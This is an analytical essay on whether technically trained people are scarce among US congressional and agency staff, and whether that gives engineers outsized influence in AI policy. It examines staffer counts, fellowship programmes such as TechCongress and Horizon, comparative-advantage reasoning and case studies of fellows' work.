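# Are Technologists Scarce in Government, and Does That Give STEM People an Advantage in AI Policy?

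## The argument and who makes it

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, regulations, standards and spending decisions that governments use to steer how companies and public bodies build and use AI. In the United States, aides to members of Congress, federal agency officials and White House advisers prepare most of these decisions. Several organisations argue that few of them understand the technology, and that engineers and scientists who take policy jobs can therefore have unusual influence.

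Three organisations make most of the argument. TechCongress is a nonprofit that places technologists (people with training or work experience in computing, engineering or a related science) in congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, also a nonprofit, runs a similar fellowship and a free advice website, Emerging Tech Policy Careers. 80,000 Hours advises people who want to do a lot of good with their careers, and gives high priority to preventing AI catastrophes. All three recruit or advise technologists, so they have some stake in the argument. The philanthropy Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours and has supported Horizon. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations would be.

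### How policy staff work

Congress has two main kinds of policy staff, personal and committee. Personal staff work for one member, and according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, their office handles constituents' problems, scheduling and press as well as policy. An aide there usually covers several subjects without deep knowledge of most of them. Committee staff specialise in their committee's subjects and do much more of the drafting. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, handles AI research and industry standards, while the appropriations committees control the money for research and for the agencies. Committee posts carry more influence over AI policy and attract more competition, so people often start in a personal office and move across. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and staff of the majority party generally get more done.

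The executive branch has a different division, between civil servants and political appointees. Civil servants mostly carry out policy and stay on when the presidency changes hands, while appointees set direction and arrive and leave with an administration. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019, revised July 2023) estimates that there are about 4,000 appointees and about 7,000 posts in the Senior Executive Service, the layer of senior managers just below them. 80,000 Hours generally advises against entering at the bottom of the civil service because reaching a senior post takes so long.

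Fellows are the smallest group, and the one that matters most to this argument. A congressional fellow joins an office for a fixed term, often paid by an outside organisation. According to a job notice from TechCongress (2026), its fellows choose a placement with a member or a committee, report to a senior staffer such as the legislative director, and do much the same work as other staff. Early-career fellows stay for ten months and mid-career fellows for twelve. Horizon also places people in federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress placed only 14 fellows in 2025 and hoped to recruit 20 for 2026 (TechCongress, 2025).

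Members and agency heads rely on all these people because nobody can master every subject legislators deal with. In its current career review, 80,000 Hours writes that politicians "rely heavily on people they trust to help them develop views", and in the same passage it treats being liked as part of the job, alongside knowing the subject. The World Economic Forum's *We must bridge the gap between technology and policymaking* (2019), which comes from outside the recruiting organisations, describes this dependence as normal and even healthy. It argues that elected officials have long managed to regulate specialised fields they barely understand because someone on their staff, or a colleague they trust, does understand them. The article criticises officials for not seeing that they need technologists on their policy teams too.

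### The argument in five premises

No proponent lays the argument out formally. Pieced together from what they write, it runs roughly like this:

1. Technical literacy, meaning enough understanding of how a technology works to judge claims and proposals about it, is rare among policy staff.
2. AI policy needs technical literacy to succeed.
3. Staff shape the decisions that elected and appointed officials make.
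4. A technologist can learn the rest of the job: procedure, political judgement, clear briefing, winning colleagues' trust.
5. The policy post is worth more than the technical work the person gives up to take it.

If all five premises hold, a technologist who wants AI to go well should take the policy post. Without the last premise, the argument supports only the much weaker claim that technologists would be useful in government.

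**Rarity.** The proponents differ a good deal over how rare technical literacy is. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance*, a career review aimed at people with quantitative training, goes furthest: such people are "badly undersupplied in governance and policy work", with far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Techies Wanted*, is milder on Congress, where it calls a technical background "somewhat uncommon among staffers". (A contractor for Open Philanthropy wrote the post between mid-2024 and early 2025, so it comes from the same circle of funding.)

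TechCongress is more careful still. On its *About Us* page, it offers to "bridge the divide of knowledge and experience between politics and tech" and calls itself a pipeline for expertise into the public sector. It does not say there that Congress lacks experts of its own, though the need for a pipeline suggests it. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, is blunter. It judges that Congress has yet to show the "necessary capacity and expertise" to do its constitutional job in dealing with much new technology.

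Horizon's version concerns recruitment and is more specific than a claim of general shortage. Horizon tells applicants that the government struggles to find and keep technical experts, and it presents its fellows as a way to fill the gap. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* (2023), Horizon teaches policy to people with technical expertise and then helps them secure placements of one or two years. If willing experts exist but don't know how to get in, a fellowship addresses the problem directly. If experts leave because of pay or bureaucracy, a fellowship supplies them for a year or two, but the office then loses their expertise unless they stay.

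None of these statements comes with a count, and "badly undersupplied" and "somewhat uncommon" would justify rather different career decisions.

The best example of why AI policy needs technical literacy comes from export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips above a performance threshold. Within months, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same design but one specification lowered just enough to fall below the threshold. Everyone agreed on the rule's goal, but its definition let the chip through, which shows that a technical detail can decide whether a rule works. The case doesn't show that the drafters lacked engineers, or that one more engineer would have foreseen the workaround.

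*Techies Wanted* has a smaller story that bears more directly on individual technical literacy. An influential policymaker reportedly did not know that fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a finished model and can remove its safeguards) takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original training. After learning this, the policymaker is said to have come to support restricting the open release of some models. The author heard the story second-hand and names nobody, so it is weak evidence, but it is relevant because it describes a fact that any machine learning student knows changing someone's position on a live policy question.

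TechCongress (2025) makes a more modest case for the same need, writing on its blog that congressional offices, agencies and think tanks rely on experts who can "translate technical ideas into accessible language". This requires being able to explain the research, which is less demanding than doing it.

**Influence.** The claim that staff shape decisions is the least controversial of the five, and 80,000 Hours makes it most fully. Its current career review argues that decision makers defer to experts so often that "even people in relatively junior roles can make a big difference". In the older article, 80,000 Hours tries to estimate this influence by dividing the government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level, which gives about $425 million a year for each political appointee and $700,000 for each federal employee. It warns that the method counts the same money several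 times and probably overstates the influence of junior people most.

The rest of the support is testimony. For the original article, 80,000 Hours spoke with three senior officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, three congressional staffers, and some advisers and researchers. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees could name a large positive effect they had had, though 80,000 Hours could not check their stories. They more often described stopping a harmful policy than starting a good one. If that holds for AI, it helps the argument, since a person who can spot an unworkable definition in a draft may do a lot of good without originating a bill. But 80,000 Hours concedes in the same article that most of a staffer's work will barely affect the outcome, because so many people are involved in each decision.

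*Techies Wanted* is the most encouraging source on whether technologists can learn the non-technical side of policy work. It says that most of the roles it covers don't require "extensive political backgrounds or unusually good social skills". However, those roles include think-tank research and testing AI models, and it says congressional staff need at least adequate social and political skills. Horizon has not asked its fellows for earlier policy experience.

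80,000 Hours values both technical experience and policy training in its current review. It says that experience in industry, technical research or another field relevant to AI is "often more valuable than a generic policy background". The comparison is with a *generic* policy background, so it doesn't rank engineers above policy graduates in general. Just above it in the same list, 80,000 Hours calls policy master's degrees "particularly useful in DC", along with law degrees and relevant doctorates. It also says that political and relationship-building skills matter as much as knowledge of the subject. It suggests that engineers who lack these skills can learn them, often on the job, but leaves open whether any given engineer will.

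**Worth the sacrifice.** Hardly anyone asserts the last premise outright. TechCongress and Horizon invite people to apply for fellowships, but they don't claim that a fellowship is better than the research or engineering a fellow would otherwise do. 80,000 Hours' March 2024 newsletter, *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI*, comes closest. It suggests that technical people "may underrate their ability to contribute to AI policy", and that research on making AI systems safe isn't necessarily their main path. It doesn't say that policy is the better path for most of them.

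For the strongest technical people, 80,000 Hours has said nearly the reverse. In its 2019 article, and still in the 2023 revision, it advises anyone who has or can get a computer science doctorate from a top-ten department to consider joining a safety team at a leading AI company. It also prefers a policy job at such a company to an equally senior one in Washington. It expects the median person in AI policy to have little social impact, and bases its case for entering the field on a small chance of a very large effect.

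### Does scarcity create a comparative advantage?

One could sum this up by saying that technologists have a comparative advantage in AI policy. In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Being better at the task is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an engineer and a policy graduate can each spend a year on research or on policy work.

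| Illustrative figures | Research per year | Policy work per year | Research given up per unit of policy work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 10 units | 6 units | 1.67 units |
| Policy graduate | 1 unit | 5 units | 0.2 units |

The engineer is better at both jobs, but gives up 10/6, or about 1.67, units of research for each unit of policy work, while the graduate gives up only a fifth of a unit. The graduate therefore has the comparative advantage in policy, and the engineer has it in research.

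Scarcity matters because it can raise the value of policy work. An engineer who can produce either 10 units of research or 6 units of policy work should stay in research if the units are equally valuable, but should move if technical advice in government is so scarce that a unit of policy work is worth more than 1.67 units of research. This holds regardless of comparative advantage. The observation that few staffers can read a machine learning paper therefore supports moving only if that scarcity raises the value of policy work above this ratio.

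The 1.67 threshold is generous because it assumes that the graduate also keeps doing policy work. If there is only one post, and the engineer takes it while the graduate goes into research, policy work rises from 5 units to 6 but research falls from 10 units to 1. A unit of policy work then has to be worth more than 9 units of research for the swap to be a net gain. Economists and career advisers would call this a question of counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if this person takes the post and what happens if the next candidate does. By this measure, a fellowship that creates an extra post looks much better than an ordinary vacancy with many good applicants.

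The calculation also depends on the engineer. Suppose someone with a computer science degree and no great research prospects could produce either 2 units of research or 5 of policy work. Moving to policy would do more good if a unit of policy work is worth more than 0.4 units of research and the post is an extra one. 80,000 Hours directs the best machine learning researchers towards safety research, but tells people with a bachelor's degree in computer science that policymakers in Washington will value what they know. Perhaps the most sympathetic reading is that these pieces of advice are consistent because they are meant for technical people with different research prospects.

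The engineer can gain a comparative advantage in policy only from the kind of work involved, not from the headcount. On some tasks, such as setting a chip threshold or judging a company's safety tests, the policy graduate may accomplish almost nothing. If the graduate produces half a unit of such work a year, each unit means giving up 2 units of research, compared with 1.67 for the engineer, so the advantage shifts to the engineer. A large part of the dispute is therefore about how much of a staffer's week consists of such tasks.

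The value of an extra technologist also falls as more enter government. In the 2019 article, 80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people in government who knew advanced AI well. It guessed that about one entrant in ten would reach a senior role, so perhaps 200 people should take this path. It acknowledged that the path would eventually become less attractive than the alternatives if enough people took it, but its 2023 revision judged that the field was still "a long way away from that point".

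## How rare technical people are in government

The most quoted figure for the shortage is one man's count. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress after six years on Representative Henry Waxman's staff, wrote in 2018 that among the 3,500 legislative staff in Congress, he had found just seven (0.2%) with formal technical training.

### Seven out of 3,500

Moore thought technologists were rare on Capitol Hill well before he had a figure for how rare. As Waxman's legislative director, he had to recommend a vote on a cybersecurity bill whose privacy protections depended on anonymising personal data. According to Nextgov's *New ideas for an old institution* (2018), he found nobody in the building who could explain anonymisation. In 2015, while he was still setting up the fellowship, the Daily Herald's *Ex-Hill staffer aims to boost tech pipeline to Capitol Hill* reported that he had met "just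 a handful" of staffers with backgrounds in computer science and engineering.

The Intercept's *Congress May Lack Technical Expertise to Properly Investigate Russian Hacking* (February 2017) quoted Moore as saying, "Anecdotally, of the 15,000 staff in Congress, I'm aware of six" with a technology-related education. Roll Call's *Tech Fellowship Expands After Embarrassing Facebook Hearing* (July 2018) reported that his group had identified seven legislative staffers with a tech background. In August, the economics blog Marginal Revolution spread the version that gives seven out of 3,500, in *American government sentences to ponder*. Moore repeated that version in the Washington Post the following month, in *Tech touches every issue. That's why Congress needs to keep up*.

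Moore doesn't explain how he counted in any of these places. He was "aware of" six people and "found" seven, which sounds like a list of people he had met or heard about. Such a list gives a minimum, because it would miss someone like a legislative assistant who handles farm policy and never mentions an old physics degree. Moore was also raising money for a programme that looks more necessary the lower the number is, though the same job probably put him in touch with more of these people than almost anyone else.

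Moore (2021) later gave a higher estimate, telling a House committee in *Professionalizing & Enriching the Congressional Internship and Fellowship Experience* that at his "best estimate" fewer than twenty of nearly 3,500 legislative staff had backgrounds and training in technology. Hutton, in *Why Congress can't handle the coming decade of tech problems*, reported 20 for the same year, or around 0.2% of the workforce.

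| Source of the figure | Who counts as technical | Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Intercept, 2017 | Technology-related education | 6 | 15,000 (all staff) | 0.04% |
| Moore, 2018 | Formal technical training | 7 | 3,500 (legislative staff) | 0.2% |
| Moore, 2021 | Background and training in technology | Under 20 | Nearly 3,500 (legislative staff) | Under 0.6% |
| Hutton, on 2021 | Technically trained | 20 | About 10,000 (implied) | 0.2% |

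The counts in the first two rows differ by one person, but the share is five times higher in the second, nearly all because the denominator is smaller. The 15,000 includes schedulers, press aides and people who answer constituents' letters, who aren't expected to judge a chip threshold. For a claim about policy advice, 3,500 is the better base. The 0.2% also appears twice, from counts that differ almost threefold, so anyone who saw only the percentages would think that nothing had changed between 2018 and 2021.

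Something had probably changed, since Moore told the committee that Congress was hiring technical staff, including some former TechCongress fellows. But he had also had three more years to meet people, and the figures can't distinguish new hiring from his knowing more people.

If Moore missed nine out of every ten technical staffers, the true number in 2021 was about 200. That would be nearly 6% of legislative staff, and more than 300 of the 535 members' offices would still not have one. Technical staffers would therefore be rare even if the count was far too low, but the 0.2% figure isn't reliable enough to support an argument.

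No systematic count of congressional staff by degree appears to exist. In his testimony, Moore asked Congress to recruit data scientists to gather statistics on its staff, and to keep a public register of fellows and their expertise so that offices could find the experts already working in Congress. The nearest thing to a check covers only the two intelligence committees. Reporters at The Intercept went through staff lists and LinkedIn profiles and found mostly lawyers, policy specialists and budget experts, along with a House aide who had reportedly done technical work at the National Security Agency. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, doubted that even this aide had the right background for tracing a hack to its source, so whether the aide counts as technical depends on the definition used.

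### Who counts as technical

Technical people seem much less rare on Capitol Hill under a wider definition. In the Belfer Center's *Building a 21st Century Congress* (2020), Mike Miesen and Laura Manley write that many personal offices and committees already employ professionals from STEM fields (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). They give no number, but "many" is plausible because the American Association for the Advancement of Science has been sending people with doctorates to Congress and federal agencies since 1973. Their definition includes an epidemiologist on a health committee, whom Moore's count of seven would exclude.

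None of their interviewees, who included members of Congress, staffers and nonprofit leaders, thought Congress had enough STEM expertise. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people would say Congress has enough expertise in any field.

TechCongress has itself moved towards the wider definition. In 2015 Moore described the ideal fellow as someone coming out of a graduate programme with a background in engineering or computer science. Khan recalls in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that the programme looked for STEM degrees or experience in its early years. It has since taken journalists, geneticists, public health researchers and economists, and in 2026 it piloted places for people who know about climate, space, criminal justice or the delivery of digital services. The change started earlier than Khan's account suggests. Moore was already taking "a very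 broad view" of the word technologist in 2017, according to FedScoop's *Congress needs more tech expertise. This fellowship is trying to help out*, and one fellow that year was a former technology editor at The Economist.

TechCongress has decent reasons to define "technologist" broadly. Housing and health policy now involve a lot of technology, and Khan says congressional offices were eager for people with mixed experience. But the best-known measure of the shortage uses a narrower definition than TechCongress's placement total does, so some of the "technologists" TechCongress has placed would not have made Moore's list.

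The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) applies published criteria to a database of every state legislator. In March 2025, 231 of 7,523 legislators (3.07%) had science, engineering or healthcare backgrounds, down from 309 the previous September. Most of the 231 were doctors, nurses and other health professionals. Only 72 were scientists and 22 were engineers, so engineers made up about 0.3% of all legislators.

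The fall of a quarter also has little to do with technologists, since scientists and engineers together went from 100 to 94. The rest of the drop must be in healthcare, where the Policy Lab's numbers are inconsistent. It gives 193 health professionals in one place, but its figures for men and women add up to 137, and only the smaller number fits the total of 231. In any case, these are elected politicians, who can hire the expertise they lack if they have the budget.

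### Who works on AI in Congress now

Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, an October article for Transformer, that no member of the House appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican who introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, plans to be the first. His office is recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

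This finding is about specialisation and only loosely about training. A staffer with a computer science degree who covers AI, broadband and veterans' affairs would be consistent with it. Moran's post could also go to someone who isn't a technologist, since his office will accept expertise in AI, policy research or national security.

Irwin also explains that the absence may matter less than it seems, because personal offices usually get technical knowledge from committee staff, whose briefings they adapt to their member's priorities. Moran doesn't sit on the committees that handle most major AI legislation, so he has more reason than most members to hire his own expert. The majority party picks most committee staff, and Democrats take over the House in January, so a good share of the few AI experts in Congress could be replaced within months.

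### The executive branch

Federal agencies employ far more scientists. *More Than 10,000 Federal Scientists Left the U.S. Government in 2025*, an article in the newsletter The Intellectualist (2026), reports that 10,109 people with doctorates in STEM or health fields left between January and November 2025, nearly 14% of all such federal employees. If both figures are right, the government had more than 70,000 of these employees at the start of the year, too many to call rare. But the losses were mainly at agencies that work on medical research, environmental standards and climate, so the total is a poor guide to how many people in government understand AI.

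The best evidence on AI skills comes from job advertisements. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. The share mentioning AI rose from zero to around 8% by 2024, when the Biden administration was trying to hire several hundred AI specialists. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Listings don't show how many people were hired, and they probably undercount AI jobs, because some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up the use of AI never mention it. Many of the specialists who joined in 2024 were easy to dismiss when the Trump administration cut staff in early 2025, because new federal employees serve a probationary period. Brookings could not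 establish how many lost their jobs.

The administration has since tried to bring engineers in. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career technology workers for two years. OPM wanted 1,000 recruits in the first cohort. About 60 had started by June 2026 and about 500 by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials complained about slow onboarding and the rules on veterans' preference in hiring. An OPM spokesperson said that agencies were "hungry for this talent" and that the programme would reach its goal. In July, Jamison's *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (2026) reported that a parallel scheme for the Pentagon aims to recruit hundreds more engineers with AI and data skills.

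Many people seem to want these jobs. The Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Two weeks later, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told graduates of another technology fellowship that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Agencies can have many applicants and still lack talent if they take a long time to hire. Most of these recruits will build and run government systems, so even a full Tech Force would add few people who write rules about AI.

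### Too few technologists, too few staff or too few posts

A congressional office may lack technical advice because no technologist wants to work there, because it has too few staff of any kind, or because nobody will pay for the position. Career guides aimed at engineers mainly address the first explanation, which has the weakest evidence.

The general shortage of congressional staff is the best documented, because the Congressional Research Service tracks staff numbers. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, uses its data to show that House committees employed 1,947 people in 1994 and 1,258 a year later. Speaker Newt Gingrich had kept his promise to cut committee staff by a third. The number never recovered, and by 2023 it was 1,170.

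Lenhart, who worked in Congress as a technologist from 2020 to 2023, gives the House antitrust investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook as her example of good technology policy. Over 16 months, committee staff collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. An engineer could have helped interpret some of that material, but most of the work needed people with time to read and ask questions. If an office has nobody free to follow up on what its one technologist notices, another investigator may be more useful than a second technologist.

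Congress lost technical staff in the same round of cuts. The Office of Technology Assessment had produced more than 750 studies for legislators since the 1970s, on subjects from nuclear weapons to climate change. Congress defunded it in 1995 and its 120 employees left, as Cato Unbound's *Congress's Tech Policy Knowledge Gap* (2019) recounts. Many Republicans at the time thought the office was wasteful and biased against them. Two other support agencies, the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, have since taken on part of its work. A tally of legislative staff like Moore's doesn't include their experts.

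In late October 2026, a bipartisan group of House members, including Democrat Mark Takano and Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill to revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology. The new office would have to answer questions from Congress within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). The bill specifies no funding, similar bills have failed in earlier Congresses, and this one had about two months to pass.

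Moore's account of the supply of technologists is the most useful because it contradicts the simple scarcity argument, which benefits his own programme, TechCongress. He testified that technologists were absent from Congress, but "not for lack of supply". TechCongress had received 865 applications in the past year, some from people willing to take six-figure pay cuts. He blamed the way Congress recruits, through family connections, campaign work, unpaid internships and first jobs that pay $28,000. He had earlier told Nextgov that there was also a cultural reason, which was that "lawyers hire other lawyers".

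Money is the other obstacle. Moore told The Intercept that even offices that wanted technical staff could not afford them. On a fixed budget, hiring an engineer may mean losing a lawyer. A fellowship avoids this problem because someone else pays the fellow. TechCongress was offering fellows $80,000 in 2018. Moore says in Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech* that the average fellow in 2019 had offers from eight offices, and that some senators made the pitch themselves. This is good evidence that offices want technologists who cost them nothing, but it doesn't show that they would give up another member of staff to get one.

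### Rare among staff, common among applicants

The programmes are small relative to the interest in them. TechCongress has placed nearly 140 people since 2015, and Horizon reports more than 150 placements since 2022, including some in agencies and think tanks. TechCongress had 16 fellows in 2021, roughly one for every 54 of the 865 applications, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same year. Moore hoped at the time to reach 24 fellows within two years, but the programme placed 15 in January 2026.

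The counterfactual impact of creating an extra post through a fellowship belongs to the funder, not the fellow, because there are so many applicants that someone else would have filled it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office gets no useful advice without a technologist and 100 units a year from the last fellow to make the cut. If the first applicant below the cut would have supplied 95, the fellow's counterfactual impact is 5, although the office receives all 100. Little research is lost when the fellow takes the place if the two are equally good engineers, because the one who stays behind carries on with similar work. An outstanding applicant who would supply 140 units would add 45, because they would displace the same applicant who would have supplied 95.

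The 95 could be too high. In Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an evaluation of the programme's first three classes, one fellow attributed their success more to being an activist than a technologist, and conceded that there weren't enough technologists with policy experience to fill a fellowship. If the runner-up writes excellent code but can't tell what a senator could get passed, they might supply only 60 units, and the fellow's impact rises to 40. If the programme would otherwise have left the place empty, the fellow's impact is the full 100. The effect of an additional good applicant therefore depends on why TechCongress has stayed at around 15 fellows. If it lacks money, that applicant mostly displaces another one. If it has the money but can't find enough people who would do well in Congress, the applicant adds a fellow.

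In an ordinary staff job, by contrast, most of the competition is not technical. For a post like Moran's, the next-best candidate may be a national security generalist who would supply 30 units of technical advice where an engineer would supply 100. The scarcity of technologists among staff then raises the engineer's counterfactual impact, provided that the office picks the engineer and the engineer is about as good as the generalist at the rest of the job.

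## How technical knowledge becomes influence

Technical advice affects a law only if someone with the power to act on it does so. In a congressional office, a staffer responsible for technology usually works out which of the claims reaching the office are true. The staffer then turns that judgement into a hearing question, a letter or bill text, which the member may or may not use.

### From portfolio to decision

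A member's committee seats largely determine which subjects each staffer covers. A House office typically has one staffer for each of its member's committees, according to a former aide in LegBranch's *You have 48 hours to become a tech expert*. This aide covered the Judiciary Committee and had to be an expert on a narrow point of patent policy one Tuesday and on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by that Thursday. Representative Moran told Irwin that the staffers who handle AI also cover other subjects.

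The instructions aides get can also be vague. Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff on AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), he says aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Such an aide partly chooses which problem to work on, so a technologist may have more influence at this stage than later, when colleagues are arguing over the wording of a bill.

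Lobbyists appear once a bill starts to move. In *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (Hendrix, 2023), Anna Lenhart, the former congressional technologist, says they ask for changes and exaggerate the harm a provision would do. Aides who cover many subjects don't always have time to check these claims. Companies most often told Lenhart that a proposal was too complicated to work, or that they didn't have the data or system in question. An engineer can often tell whether such an objection is plausible, or at least knows what to ask next.

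Any well-read generalist could also rebut a company's claim that data doesn't exist, without engineering knowledge. Lenhart expected the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms disclose how they operate, to defeat that objection. A company can hardly tell Congress that the data doesn't exist if it already reports it in Europe.

The last stage is the member's decision, which outsiders seldom see. *Techies Wanted* gives a second-hand account of a policymaker who "apparently" changed position after learning how cheap fine-tuning is. This would be a good example if it is accurate. The author also knows of influential policymakers who didn't understand what "open sourcing" means, how fast AI is improving, or that many companies want to build agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

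Anyone could correct these misunderstandings in an hour's briefing, so a technologist on the staff is more useful than an outside briefer mainly because they are there to notice the mistake. It also matters who does the explaining, because a policymaker who hears only one implication of a true fact may still get a lopsided view. For example, cheap fine-tuning makes safeguards easy to remove, but it also lets universities and small firms adapt a model they could never afford to train, which is an argument for open release.

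### What ten fellows did

The most detailed account of technologists' work in Congress is David Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, an evaluation that TechCongress commissioned in 2018. Shorr interviewed ten fellows: two from the first class, three from the second and five about three months into their terms. He also interviewed seven senior staffers, four Democrats and three Republicans, who had supervised eight of the ten.

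Shorr writes that he wasn't judging performance or looking for weaknesses as a typical evaluator would, and he put his suggestions for improving the programme in a separate confidential report. Two of the supervisors came from offices that had liked their fellow enough to hire them. So the interviews are good evidence of fellows' daily work but weak evidence of its quality.

Shorr asked the fellows which tools they had used. Seven mentioned letters from members to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings and five had taken part in office meetings. Three had organised or attended roundtables, and three had written internal memos or reports. Only two had worked on bills. Amendments, resolutions, commissioning studies and finding information at short notice each got one mention.

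Letters are easy to learn and quick to send, which probably explains their popularity. One fellow thought letters could shame recipients into acting, while another said an office that really cared about an issue should legislate. Bills take much longer, and half the fellows had been in their jobs only three months, so the count may understate how much drafting a fellow does over a full term.

Some of the most interesting work fits none of these categories. One fellow called other offices to talk them out of technology proposals the fellow considered misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Another noticed in their first month that an agency had failed to make legally required updates to its privacy protections, though a careful lawyer might have caught that too.

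Fellows and supervisors agreed that technologists were particularly useful in meetings with companies and other outside interests. Some committee offices receive these visitors almost constantly, often to be lobbied, and staff who don't know how a product works have little basis for doubting what they hear. Fellows, whom Shorr calls "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors", could challenge a claim on the spot.

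This skill depends on the subject. After disagreeing with two other fellows about an issue in their own specialty, one fellow worried about sounding confident on subjects outside it. An expert in machine learning may be no better than a lawyer at judging a claim about radio spectrum.

The supervisors compared these fellows with fellows from other programmes. One thought they were as good as the others, and better than some Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health policy fellows, who tended to watch rather than take part. Another preferred them to the scientists sent by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, who had trouble getting beyond their research specialties.

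These comparisons are all between different kinds of experts. Neither Shorr nor any other research discussed in this section compares technologists with generalists in similar posts. A capable lawyer with the same free year and no other subjects to cover would quite possibly have done nearly as well.

A researcher could test this by comparing the letters, hearing questions and amendments of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that wanted one but didn't get one. There should be plenty of offices in the second group, since fellows tend to have several offers. The comparison would be imperfect, because fellows presumably choose the offices where they expect to accomplish most.

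### How many stay

TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them (27%) had moved into permanent congressional jobs, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers*. The 35 appear to include everyone who ever made the move, so fewer may be working in Congress now. One of the latest five advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and data centre permits, and another covers technology export controls for the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

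These hires are in some ways better evidence than the interviews. A supervisor loses nothing by praising a fellow the office gets for free, but hiring one uses salary that could have paid for someone else. At least some offices therefore value technologists enough to give up another hire.

The 27% is hard to interpret beyond that. TechCongress doesn't say how many fellows received offers, and some of those who left may have turned one down for better pay. An office that hired its fellow may also have done so because it liked the person, and would have been just as willing to hire a good lawyer. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, gives a figure of 100% for Horizon, but that counts everyone who stayed in any policy or public service role.

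### Who did the work?

A fellow's contribution to an AI bill is usually hard to separate from the office's. TechCongress lists support for Senator John Thune's AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023 among its fellows' achievements. The bill, on which Thune worked with Senator Amy Klobuchar, would have made companies assess the impact of their AI systems and certify the riskier ones themselves. A senator would normally make the decisions to work with a Democrat and to choose self-certification over government approval. TechCongress doesn't name the fellow or describe the work, so the fellow might have written the technical definitions or collected comments on someone else's draft.

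Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips, presents a similar problem. Banks introduced it in August 2025, and the Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill. His office had hosted a Horizon fellow. The Washington Examiner asked the office whether the fellow had helped shape Banks's bill but got no reply, according to its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

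This vagueness comes partly from the job itself. One fellow Shorr interviewed defined success as "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for". A fellowship programme and its critics both have reason to overstate how much of a bill a fellow wrote, while the office has reason to credit the member.

Lenhart's work is easier to assess because she has described it herself. She trained in both engineering and policy, and TechCongress lists a degree in civil engineering and engineering public policy and a master's in public policy. She was working at IBM when TechCongress placed her with the House antitrust subcommittee in 2020. Competition Policy International reported that the subcommittee took her on as a technical expert to help finish its investigation of the four big technology companies, within a few months of hiring an additional lawyer.

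She told Hendrix that she had expected to work on automated decision systems, then realised that the companies were using them for much of the conduct under investigation. For example, Amazon's software gave the prominent "buy box" on a product page to Amazon's own products. She studied the cloud computing and browser markets, and spent late nights reading the companies' documents.

The investigation began before Lenhart arrived, and its leaders were lawyers, including Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It would have gone ahead without Lenhart, perhaps with a weaker analysis of cloud computing. She would have had no documents to read without the committee's staff, and she gives them the credit. She says the four chief executives were surprised at the July 2020 hearing by how specific the questions were.

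One of Shorr's fellows blamed the feeble questioning of Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 on a lack of technical staff. The 2020 panel had a technologist, but it also had more than a year of evidence, so comparing the two hearings can't show which mattered more. Technical skill and committee capacity seem to have complemented each other here, but only capacity was indispensable to the investigation.

The investigation led to several bills, but Lenhart left Congress disappointed that they had not passed. She counts other gains, including more money for the FTC, which helped it hire technologists. As an adviser to Representative Lori Trahan, she also worked on a bill to give researchers access to social media data, an issue many of the public interest groups she approached had never thought about. A technologist in a member's personal office can apparently introduce people to a new idea, even without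 the votes to pass it.

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 got further. Committee staff led the drafting, and the committee approved the bill almost unanimously, but it then met opposition from California Democrats. Lenhart gave Hendrix several reasons why such bills stall:

- Voters rarely call their representatives about technology policy.
- New rules for companies need 60 votes in the Senate, whereas Democrats could pass climate spending with 50 under the budget process.
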